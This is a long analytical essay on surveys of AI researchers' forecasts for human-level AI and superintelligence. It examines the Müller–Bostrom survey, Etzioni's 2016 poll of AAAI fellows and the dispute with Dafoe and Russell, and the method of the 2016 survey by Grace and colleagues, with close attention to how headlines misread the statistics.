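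The rest of the book is about what a superintelligence could do and what it would be inclined to do. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed the book's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is "itself a serious possibility". This thesis depends on superintelligence having a real chance of arriving at some point, but not on when, so Bostrom could have made the argument without the survey.

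Some coverage was less restrained than the book. Slate published an excerpt under the title *You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines*. The MetaFilter post *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) collected it with other pieces.

### "This century" and "we simply don't know"

In December 2014 Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, cited the survey in a World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He cited only the TOP100 results and wrote that AI scientists "strongly expect" HLMI this century but find it very hard to say when. That is a fair summary, since the median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2070 and the dates varied very widely. He also wrote that they expect superintelligence within the next few decades after HLMI. "Expect" was too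 strong here, because the TOP100's median probability of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was only 50%. He did not mention that 71 of the 100 scientists had not replied.

Muehlhauser then questioned whether anyone should rely on such figures. AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting, and he called their record at predicting AI progress "mixed at best". He cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trend analyses tended to be more accurate than expert opinion. But he thought those methods were hard to apply to HLMI because it depends on unpredictable breakthroughs in algorithms. He therefore advised readers to distrust confident claims in either direction.

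The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that promotes research on AI safety, drew mainly on the disagreement among experts. Its page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* rejects both the belief that superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century and the belief that it certainly won't. FLI wrote that all the surveys reach the same conclusion, that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know."

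FLI's example was a poll at its own first conference, held in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, described the meeting as bringing together leading AI builders from universities and industry with experts in economics, law and ethics. FLI has described the AI researchers' answers in three ways:

- On the myths page, the median year for at least a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2045, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.
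- In the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, most of them guessed that it would happen before 2060.
- In the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ*, most put the odds above 50% for this century, and many gave a much shorter timeline.

All three descriptions can be true of the same answers, but readers of the first learn that experts disagree widely, while readers of the other two learn that most experts expect human-level AI within a lifetime. None of the descriptions includes how many people answered. The researchers had accepted an invitation to discuss AI's opportunities and pitfalls, so they may not have been typical of the field. Their median does, though, fall between the AGI participants' 2040 and the TOP100's 2050 in the Müller–Bostrom survey.

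A survey can show both that experts expect human-level AI this century and that they disagree about it, because the first claim concerns the median answer and the second concerns the spread. The disagreement makes early dates harder to dismiss, but it supports late dates just as much. FLI accepted this and argued that people need only think the risk is "non-negligible" to support a modest investment in safety research, just as they insure a house without expecting it to burn down.

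### "1 in 5 experts"

On 27 May 2015 the security company Sophos published an article on its news site, Naked Security, headlined *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*. It opened by stating that about 18% of experts believed this. The 18% was the average probability that respondents gave to an existential catastrophe, assuming HLMI would exist, rather than the share of experts who expected one.

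With an average of 18%, anywhere from 0% to 36% of respondents could have thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. If more than 36% had given it at least a 50% chance, the average would have exceeded 18% even if all the others had answered zero.

The headline made the experts look more certain than they were and their worry look less widespread. A reader would conclude that four experts in five saw no existential threat, although many of them may have given it a 5% or 10% chance. Finding out how many were worried requires choosing a threshold and counting the individual answers that meet it. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell did this for the TOP100 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and reported that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes together.

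Naked Security made two further mistakes. It wrote that Oxford researchers had surveyed 550 prominent experts, but that was roughly the number invited, and only 170 answered. It also reported that just over half the respondents were optimistic, just under a third expected a "bad" outcome and a fifth an "extremely bad" one. The "third" already includes the "fifth", so the three figures add up to about 100% even though they omit the 17% assigned to a neutral outcome. Further down, the article listed all five percentages correctly.

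It then tried to allow for the people who hadn't replied, arguing that even if all of them would have chosen a good outcome, one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still be expecting "the end of days". This again confuses the share of researchers with the average probability they gave, but the calculation is useful. If every non-respondent had given catastrophe a probability of zero, the average over everyone invited would have been about 5.5%, and the average over the TOP100 a little over 2%. The true averages can't be lower than these, because nobody can give a probability below zero.

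Ron Bailey's 2014 review of Bostrom's book for Reason magazine led to a similar argument on the forum LessWrong. In a discussion titled *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, one reader quoted the claim that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years and nearly all expected it by the end of the century. Another objected that the real finding was that half of them gave it a 10% probability by 2022. A further reply defended the claim by pointing to a graph in the paper that plots the share of respondents who were 10%, 50% or 90% confident of HLMI by each year.

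The 10% claim could therefore be right for one level of confidence and wrong for another, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify a level. The "nearly all" claim is easier to test. When asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", too many for "nearly all" to have been confident of human-level AI by 2100.

Scott Alexander made the opposite mistake to Bailey's critic in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a widely shared Slate Star Codex post of May 2015. He wrote that "on average, 75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI, which presents the median probability respondents gave as the share of respondents who thought it likely. He did warn that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to reply.

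### "Actual AI researchers"

Alexander was answering articles that dismissed the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates because none of them was an AI researcher. He quoted one from Popular Science, whose writer said that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". In another, Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, reported that Naam had consulted Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and three others. Littman told him that "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" were "simply not realistic".

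Four researchers picked by a writer are much weaker evidence than a survey, even one with a poor response rate. Alexander called Naam's choices cherry-picked and replied with his own list of ten living researchers, including Russell, Sutton and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He included only prestigious figures who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", so nobody who was unworried and expected slow progress could have qualified. The list disproves the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but it doesn't show how common the concern was. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, was therefore wrong to recommend it on FLI's site as a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions.

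Many people first learned about the subject from popular essays like these. In 2016 Alexander tested how persuasive they were and reported the results in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He used readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four pieces on AI risk, including Tim Urban's 2015 essay for the website Wait But Why, or an unrelated essay as a placebo.

The critics' better argument was about the survey's sample. Dreyfus had already called the questionnaire biased, and Walsh later objected that AGI researchers supplied too many of the replies. Alexander and Bostrom both conceded that the sample might be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser's use of the TOP100 alone answers the complaint about enthusiasts and philosophers well, but it doesn't address the complaint that sceptics didn't reply.

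It is also doubtful whether AI researchers are the right people to ask about harm. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared them to bakers, who know how to make cakes but aren't thereby experts on the future of the cake industry or the health effects of cake. Another replied that nobody seemed to be good at predicting this sort of thing, and that outsiders would know too little about AI to do better. If the comparison is fair, it weakens the survey and Naam's appeal to researchers equally.

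Sceptics also thought human-level AI too distant to worry about. A reader commenting on the Sophos article quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared fears of runaway AI to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that "warp drives are just around the corner". Alexander found that most sceptical articles argued that nobody was near human-level AI or had an obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points and said that the leading people who worried about AI risk did too.

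A forecast date is not an argument that AI will be dangerous, and Bostrom and Muehlhauser did not treat it as one. Muehlhauser wrote that both of them expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. He wanted research to start early because he thought making such systems safe would take several decades. Like Littman, he rejected the idea that machines would "wake up" and turn malicious. He was concerned that a capable system might harm people as a side effect of pursuing some ordinary goal. The survey couldn't settle the disagreement over this risk, because respondents were asked how good or bad the impact would be, but not how any harm would come about.

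But the date does affect how much work is worth doing now. The Future of Life Institute attributed the different priorities of Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic then at Baidu, to his longer timelines, since someone who expects human-level AI much later will naturally put short-term problems first. Muehlhauser admitted that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research. If so, some early work would be wasted, and more of it the later HLMI arrived. Müller and Bostrom's closing argument relied on arrival within "a few decades", so doubts about the dates weaken it more than they do the argument of Bostrom's book.

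Some sceptics thought the fear itself was harmful. The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2016) warned that myths about AI were spreading faster than the technology was advancing and could hold back economic growth and social progress. That is a reasonable objection to headlines such as "1 in 5 experts", but much less so to the modest research spending that FLI and Muehlhauser asked for.

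## Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows and the rebuttals

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute also thought the press made too much of AI's long-term risks. He objected that Bostrom's main evidence on when human-level AI might arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he ran his own survey, which he believed refuted that evidence. He published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". On 2 November, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked the experts about any threat.

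### One question and four boxes

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes an anonymous questionnaire that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The AAAI honours fellows for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. Eighty replied (41%). Walsh names four of the respondents: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Peter Norvig, co-author with Russell of a standard AI textbook.

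Etzioni quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book: an intellect far ahead of the cleverest people in nearly everything, including wisdom and social skills. He then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts thought the fellows might have entered numbers that Etzioni later grouped, but Walsh says they chose from four answers.

| Answer | Period, counted from March 2016 | Share of replies | People | Share of the 193 asked |
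|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | To March 2026 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | March 2026 to March 2041 | 7.5% | 6 | 3% |
| In more than 25 years | After March 2041 | 67.5% | 54 | 28% |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 | 10% |
| No reply | – | – | 113 | 59% |

The ten-year period ended in March 2026 without any machine that fits the definition, so events have not yet contradicted any of the 80 answers.

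Etzioni's poll was in several ways a better sample of senior AI scientists than Müller and Bostrom's TOP100. It had 80 replies instead of 29, and a higher response rate. The request also came from the fellows' own professional association, whereas Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of the TOP100 had never heard of them. Still, more than half the fellows did not answer. The share of all 193 fellows who would have ticked "never" could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of the nonrespondents would have, to 69%, if all of them would have.

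The question was much weaker than the sample because it did not mention probability. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2041, a 60% chance by 2100 and a 70% chance that it would ever arrive would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", and the results would not have shown the 20%. That option also had no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it centuries later. *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, an article on the bioethics news site BioEdge, quotes one fellow as answering, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

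Etzioni also put Bostrom's name in the question. Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid any link with a particular camp, and the fellows' comments suggest they were right to. One fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. Nobody can tell from the results how many other fellows were reacting to Bostrom when they answered.

### From "more than 25 years" to "no threat"

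Etzioni's conclusion, as his critics and the press reported it, took three steps:

1. Of the fellows who replied, 92.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. Therefore few experts believe that superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

The first step is correct. The second is partly a matter of definition, and "beyond the foreseeable horizon" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can see that far, but then nobody can say how dangerous the technology will be, which is not reassuring. It could also mean that the event is too distant to matter now, but the fellows had not said that, so Etzioni needed to argue for it.

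The third step assumes that people regard something as a threat only if they expect it within 25 years. Dafoe and Russell could cite Russell himself as a counterexample. He was one of the 80 fellows and had ticked "more than 25 years", yet he thought the risk serious enough to need work already. He complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer. By the same reasoning, Bostrom would not count as worried either, since he thought the dates in his own survey gave too little weight to late arrival.

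This shows that the inference is invalid, but one fellow's opinion doesn't show how many of the other 53 who chose the same answer agreed with him. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the conclusion would presumably surprise "many other respondents" as well, but they had no more data on this than Etzioni did.

Only the "never" answers bear on whether superintelligence is a threat. A fellow who is sure that nobody will ever build a superintelligence has no reason to fear one, although she may still fear less capable machines. But some fellows who ticked "never" may have been unsure. A fellow who thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of ever arriving could reasonably have ticked "never" and still have found that chance alarming.

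### How much distance matters

Dafoe and Russell argued that ignoring catastrophic risks just because most experts expect them more than 25 years from now would also mean ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison shows that a harm can be both distant and serious, but the two cases differ in other ways. Emissions today add directly to later warming, and scientists agree on the basic mechanism, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is possible.

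Russell developed the argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the right time to start worrying depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

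This is a better argument than the comparison with climate change because it includes the time needed to make such machines safe. Thirty years is plenty if that work takes five years, but too little if it takes forty. Neither Etzioni nor Müller and Bostrom asked researchers how long the work would take, so neither survey can settle whether it's too early to begin. The asteroid is an easier case than AI because its course is known and engineers can study asteroids now.

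Dafoe and Russell also used an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story is a good warning against relying on "never", even from a leading scientist. But it's one case, chosen because the expert was wrong, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong in this direction. It also weakens all surveys of expert opinion, including the one Dafoe and Russell were defending.

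### Risks, benefits and the 15% claim

Etzioni had written that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often fail to consider what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that this did not apply to Bostrom, who expects an enormously good future if people manage to control AI. They also thought the argument was bad in general, because an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten that it produces cheap electricity.

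In 2019 Russell went further and called the argument backwards. If AI had no benefits, he argued, nobody would build it and there would be no danger. And if people fail to deal with the risks, they may lose the benefits too. For example, he pointed out that the world added only about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

Müller and Bostrom's results also show that the same group can expect both benefits and risks. On average, the TOP100 respondents gave a good outcome a 60% chance and a bad one 21%. Dafoe and Russell cited only the chance of bad outcomes, writing that more than half of the respondents gave a bad or extremely bad outcome at least a 15% chance.

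That figure was their main evidence that leading researchers were worried. Unlike Etzioni's, it bears on that claim, because Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm. But more than half of 29 respondents could be as few as 15 people, and Dafoe and Russell described the survey as one of the 100 most cited AI researchers without adding that 71 of them had not replied. The 15% also combines two very different outcomes. A respondent who gave 14% to "on balance bad", perhaps because of unemployment, and 1% to existential catastrophe would count as seeing a substantial chance of harm, but would be a weak example of the worry about existential risk that Dafoe and Russell named in their title.

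The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, announced the rebuttal and described Dafoe as one of its research associates. MIT Technology Review identified him only as an assistant professor at Yale. Readers might have wanted to know about his connection to FHI, but it doesn't affect whether Etzioni asked about a threat.

### Etzioni's response

MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni, also dated 2 November, below the rebuttal. Etzioni said his article should not have quoted the fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

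Etzioni wrote that he and his critics agreed on three critical matters: they should all avoid personal attacks, scientists should assess claims about the risk of AI using data, and the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He added that a White House report on AI had somewhat eased his concern about the media. He said they still differed on the details and that "time will tell".

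Etzioni did not answer the main objection, that his poll contained no question about a threat. He said instead that the "key point" of his article had been the need for data, and that it had offered "unique data on this topic". The data were new, but they concerned when superintelligence would arrive, not its risk. His account of the agreement also favored him. Dafoe and Russell had argued that the case for taking the risk seriously did not depend on polls, and a poll of researchers is at best indirect evidence about how a future machine would behave.

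### Do the two surveys conflict?

Etzioni presented his results as a refutation of the surveys that Bostrom had cited. Dafoe and Russell called the two sets of results "entirely consistent" and referred to a detailed analysis, which FHI's summary said had found them similar. The only comparison in their own article was that more than half of the respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50%. Dafoe and Russell inferred that most people should be expected to put superintelligence at least that far away.

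This is right if the 25 years are counted from the date of each survey, but it needs a small correction if the calendar dates are compared directly. Etzioni's 25 years ended in March 2041, and the median date for HLMI across the Müller–Bostrom survey was 2040, so at least half of those who gave a year gave one before his cut-off. But Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which comes later than HLMI, and this offsets that gap.

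A fuller comparison requires working out which of Etzioni's options a hypothetical researcher with the median views of the TOP100 would have chosen. She thinks HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's sense, is 10% likely by 2024, 50% likely by 2050 and 90% likely by 2070. She also thinks superintelligence is 5% likely to follow within two years of HLMI and 50% likely within thirty.

She would not have chosen either of the early options, because superintelligence cannot arrive before HLMI, and she gives HLMI an even chance only by 2050. To estimate her probability of superintelligence by 2041, we can draw straight lines between her answers, starting from zero in 2013, and assume that the wait from HLMI to superintelligence is the same whenever HLMI arrives. The table gives this estimate for every group in the survey.

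| Group whose median views the researcher holds | Chance of HLMI by 2041 | Chance of superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 39% | 11% |
| AGI | 52% | 22% |
| EETN | 38% | 10% |
| TOP100 | 36% | 8% |
| All | 51% | 17% |

The 8% for the TOP100 is a probability, while the 7.5% is the share of fellows who expected superintelligence in 10–25 years, so their similarity is a coincidence.

None of the figures for superintelligence comes near 50%. Anyone who took Etzioni's question to mean "By when is it more likely than not?" would therefore have chosen "more than 25 years" or "never", whichever group's views they held, including the AGI participants'. According to Walsh, Etzioni wanted to test a suspicion much like Walsh's own, that researchers outside AGI would be more cautious. Etzioni's answer options were too broad to test this, because typical members of the most and least optimistic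 groups would have given the same answer.

Most of the fellows chose "more than 25 years", which is consistent with the Müller–Bostrom survey but only weak evidence for its results. Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 and superintelligence in 2300 would have given the same answer.

### The fellows who answered "never"

A quarter of the fellows who replied ticked "never", while only 4.1% of respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey said that HLMI would never become 50% likely. Dafoe and Russell did not discuss this gap, and it makes the description "entirely consistent" hard to accept without some explanation.

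Much of the gap could come from the difference between HLMI and superintelligence. The researcher with the TOP100's median views gave answers that imply at least a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100. Whether her total passes 50% depends on what she thinks happens more than thirty years after HLMI. If she gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever arriving, her total reaches 50% only if she thinks superintelligence is at least 56% likely to follow eventually. If she puts that likelihood at 60%, her total is 54% and she ticks "more than 25 years"; if she puts it at 50%, her total is 45% and she may well tick "never". She could give either answer without having said "never" to Müller and Bostrom. Half of the TOP100 respondents thought superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was no more likely than she did.

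Etzioni's definition is also more demanding, since Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions. Someone who thinks machines cannot have wisdom might answer "never" to Etzioni and give a date to Müller and Bostrom.

The published figures don't show how large the gap is between comparable people, because Müller and Bostrom counted the "never" answers for all four groups together. Seven respondents answered "never" at the 50% mark. If all seven belonged to the TOP100, they would make up 24% of that group, almost the same as the share among the AAAI fellows. That is unlikely, but the totals do not rule it out.

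The gap could also reflect a real difference in who replied. Dreyfus had refused to fill in the Müller–Bostrom questionnaire, and other sceptics probably ignored it. AAAI fellows received Etzioni's single question from their own association and could answer it in seconds, even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense. If this brought in sceptics whom Müller and Bostrom had missed, the 25% is a useful correction to their survey and the poll's most valuable result, although it concerns whether superintelligence will arrive and is little evidence about risk.

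Doubt of this kind was not new, as the "never" votes at AI@50 show. But when a panel of AI researchers wrote in the report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, Russell described it as a sudden reversal. To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never publicly held this view before, and he suspected that they were uniting against what they saw as attacks on their field. He may be right that nobody had argued it in public, but 20 of the 80 fellows had ticked "never" in a poll he took part in, so a fair number of his colleagues probably already had such doubts.

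Walsh was more cautious than either side. He thought it was difficult to compare the two surveys and hard to conclude much from Etzioni's, because the question was ambiguous and the answers were coarse. He added that the results look similar if one equates Etzioni's question with Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90% chance of HLMI. The "never" answers are then closer together, at 25% and 16.5%, and every group's median date for a 90% chance falls well after 2041. But this treats superintelligence and HLMI as the same event, and a fellow could easily expect one and not the other.

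### Two headlines and one group of 54

Etzioni's headline is about a question that the respondents did not answer. AI Impacts lists the article under a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, which has the same fault. "Most AI fellows in a poll expect superintelligence in more than 25 years, if ever" would have been accurate, and still useful to anyone who had read that superintelligence was imminent.

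Dafoe and Russell called their reply *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. If "we" means the two of them, the title is true without a survey. AI Impacts also gives a version of the title in which "the Experts" are worried. That is a claim about the field, and it would have to rest on 29 people's answers about an outcome that combined catastrophe with milder harm. It is better supported than Etzioni's headline, because people had at least been asked the question, but the evidence is still too weak to establish it.

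Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni's data would equally support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." They meant this as a joke at his expense, but the data don't support that headline either. The 75% are the 60 fellows who gave a date of any kind. Etzioni didn't ask them whether superintelligence was inevitable, and a fellow who thought it 60% likely to arrive some day would have had good reason to choose a date.

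Etzioni's 92.5% and Dafoe and Russell's 75% both include the 54 people who ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni added them to the 20 who ticked "never" and counted them all as not expecting superintelligence in the foreseeable future. Dafoe and Russell added them to the six who expected it sooner and counted them all as expecting it eventually. The 54 presumably included some people who were very worried, like Russell, and others who thought the subject a waste of time, but the poll didn't measure how many there were of each.

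The press mostly repeated Etzioni's version. BioEdge reported that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", as though the fellows had chosen that phrase. It presented the results as the experts' opinion of Bostrom's predictions and summed it up as "Not much". But the majority's answer of "more than 25 years" did not contradict any prediction Bostrom had made.

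### Why both sides wanted the experts

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum 2018) offers a reason, drawn from research on global warming, why people argued so hard over a one-question poll. People who hear that climate scientists agree become more likely to accept the science and to support policies to reduce emissions, so those who reject the science have often tried to make the agreement look smaller than it is. Baum, who had also run the 2009 poll of AGI researchers, thought superintelligence was different because experts disagreed about whether it was possible and, if it was, when it might arrive. If he is right, any headline about what "the experts" think is likely to mislead, whichever side writes it.

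Baum also questioned what kind of expertise most AI scientists have. He compared them to television weather forecasters, who are often asked about the climate but are experts in a related subject. Meteorologists as a group have been more sceptical about global warming than most other Earth scientists. Similarly, most AI researchers work on systems for particular tasks, but reporters ask them about machines that can do everything. The comparison is weak in one respect, because decades of measurements support global warming, while there is no established science of superintelligence against which to check AI researchers' views.

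Baum suggested that some AI researchers might have a motive for their doubts. The field has gone through several periods when inflated promises led to disappointment and funding cuts, and people who remember them may dislike any talk of superintelligence. He admitted that such motives can only be inferred. An institute that studies existential risks also has reasons to find them, and having a motive for a view doesn't make the view wrong.

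### Etzioni's later argument

Etzioni did not change his mind. Russell quoted him comparing the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell objected that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had also raised concerns, and that nobody could call them ignorant of the technology.

In a later article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", Etzioni gave a better argument than the one he had based on the poll. He proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect gas. These would be advances in AI that warn of human-level machines. He argued that there is no need to prepare for a catastrophe until one of these advances occurs, and that there will still be ample time to act once it does. He compared worrying earlier to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even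 a tiny chance of an infinite reward or punishment should decide what a person does.

This supplies the step missing from the 2016 argument. If people can count on a clear warning and enough time to respond, they can leave a distant danger for later. The argument now depends on the warning coming early enough, and no longer on what the AAAI fellows thought.

*new article from oren etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if the time between the collapse of a canary and the arrival of human-level AI turned out to be short, people should start worrying much sooner, and held that other experts expected it to be short. The post also suggested that the two sides might be closer than they seemed. Etzioni objected to acting on tiny probabilities and to letting a remote danger distract from issues such as AI's effect on employment. Someone who thought the probability was more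 than tiny, and who could work on the danger without neglecting those issues, might agree with him.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, by another critic, answers the article passage by passage. He hoped Etzioni would see the reply and discuss it with him, but told regular LessWrong readers to skip it because they probably already agreed. Etzioni later repeated his case in a podcast interview, which Podknife's *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI* lists as part of a series on scepticism about AI catastrophe. By then he was arguing mainly that it was too early to worry, which is a claim about how much warning people will get. No survey of the period had asked researchers about that.

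## Sample and method of the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues

Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers completed an online questionnaire about when machines would outperform people and what would follow. The survey closed almost three months before Etzioni published his much smaller poll in September. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described their sample as larger and more representative of AI experts than that of any earlier study. Its larger size is easy to confirm, but whether it was more representative depends on whom they invited and who replied.

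### Organisers and sponsors

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They worked with Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Baobao Zhang of Yale, and Allan Dafoe of both institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the work, and the team thanked Bostrom for inspiring it.

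All three sponsors took the long-term risks of AI seriously, and Dafoe and Russell wrote their reply to Etzioni before the results were published. Sceptics therefore have a fair reason to check the questions for bias, and they can do so because AI Impacts put the questionnaire online.

The team released a preprint in May 2017. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, apologised for the delay and explained that the team had not wanted to make the results less newsworthy for academic publishers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version, which Grace and colleagues labelled a "Viewpoint", in 2018.

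### The invitation

The team tried to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors and counted 352 as respondents, a response rate of 21.5% (which they give as 21%).

The survey selected people who had published ordinary research, which is a better way to choose a sample than inviting the audience of a conference on AGI. But the sample covers machine learning rather than AI as a whole, and it includes many people early in their careers. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, and the TOP100 and the AAAI fellows were far more senior.

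The invitation email did not mention the survey's content or goals. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) recalled that the team had probably said they wanted to ask about "progress in the field", and had offered money. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had told the TOP100 that their answers would appear in Bostrom's book. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, the team promised $250 to every tenth person who completed it, an average of $25 per completed survey, which they expected to take 12 minutes.

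People who distrusted the organisers also had little reason to quit the survey partway, because the opening page gave a contact at Yale and only the closing page listed Grace and Salvatier as members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The response rate was lower than Müller and Bostrom's 31% or Etzioni's 41%, but a lower rate alone doesn't make the sample less representative of its field.

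### Who answered which questions

Nobody answered the whole questionnaire. The page numbers in the printout suggest that each person went through seven pages, with some of the content chosen at random.

| Page | Subject | What each person received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When machines will outperform people | For most, a direct question about HLMI; for the rest, questions about particular jobs and then all jobs |
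| 2 | What happens after HLMI | Questions about an "intelligence explosion" |
| 3 | How good or bad HLMI will be | The same question for everyone |
| 4 | Progress in AI | One of three topics: what drives progress, progress in the respondent's own area, or disagreements among researchers |
| 5 | Specific tasks | Four tasks out of 32 |
| 6 | Safety | An argument by Stuart Russell, or the priority of safety research |
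| 7 | The respondent's background | The same questions for everyone |

The published counts fit this reading. Each person who got the questions on what drives progress saw three of the five parts, and the parts received 333 answers in total, so about 111 people got these questions. Another 118 answered the question about misunderstandings of AI, which leaves roughly a third of the sample for the remaining topic on page 4.

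Each of the 32 tasks received between 24 and 52 answers, split between two forms of the question, so the figure of 352 researchers does not apply to every result.

Half the sample answered the questions about dates in the fixed-probabilities form and half in the fixed-years form. In earlier trials, including one with workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, people had given later forecasts in the fixed-years form. The team knew of no clear evidence on which form is more accurate, so they used both and averaged across the two.

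The paper wrongly gives the dates in the fixed-years form as 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, respondents saw 10, 20 and 40, and AI Impacts explains that the 40 was a typing error for 50. Curves fitted to the paper's dates would have placed the two later answers 25% too far in the future. AI Impacts tabulates the answers under the correct years, so the mistake is probably only in the paper's text.

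### A stricter definition of HLMI

Grace and colleagues began with Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and changed nearly every phrase.

| Müller and Bostrom | 2016 survey | Expected effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| "most human professions" | "every task" | Later, because one stubborn task is enough to delay HLMI |
| "at least as well as" | "better" | Slightly later |
| "a typical human" | "human workers" | Probably later, because a typical human can't perform surgery and a surgeon can |
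| No condition on cost | "more cheaply" | Later |
| No condition on human help | "unaided machines" | Later |
| No exemptions | Ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being accepted on a jury | Earlier |
| No comment on adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Earlier, for anyone who would otherwise have waited for firms to use the machines |

Both surveys told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so that condition can't explain a difference between them.

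On balance, the new definition should produce later dates, as Grace and colleagues expected. Grace wrote that they changed it partly because they worried people had understood the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. Later dates in 2016 therefore do not prove that researchers had become more cautious since 2013.

The phrase "every task" removes the ambiguity that Müller and Bostrom had regretted, because it doesn't depend on whether one counts professions or workers. But the exemption for human advantages is vague. One respondent might exempt only jury service, while another might also exempt nursing, live music and the priesthood because people prefer a human in those roles. The second respondent would require less of machines and might well give an earlier date.

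Respondents who received the questions about jobs forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If occupations are made up of tasks, this can't come later than HLMI, but respondents expected it much later.

### From three answers to a curve

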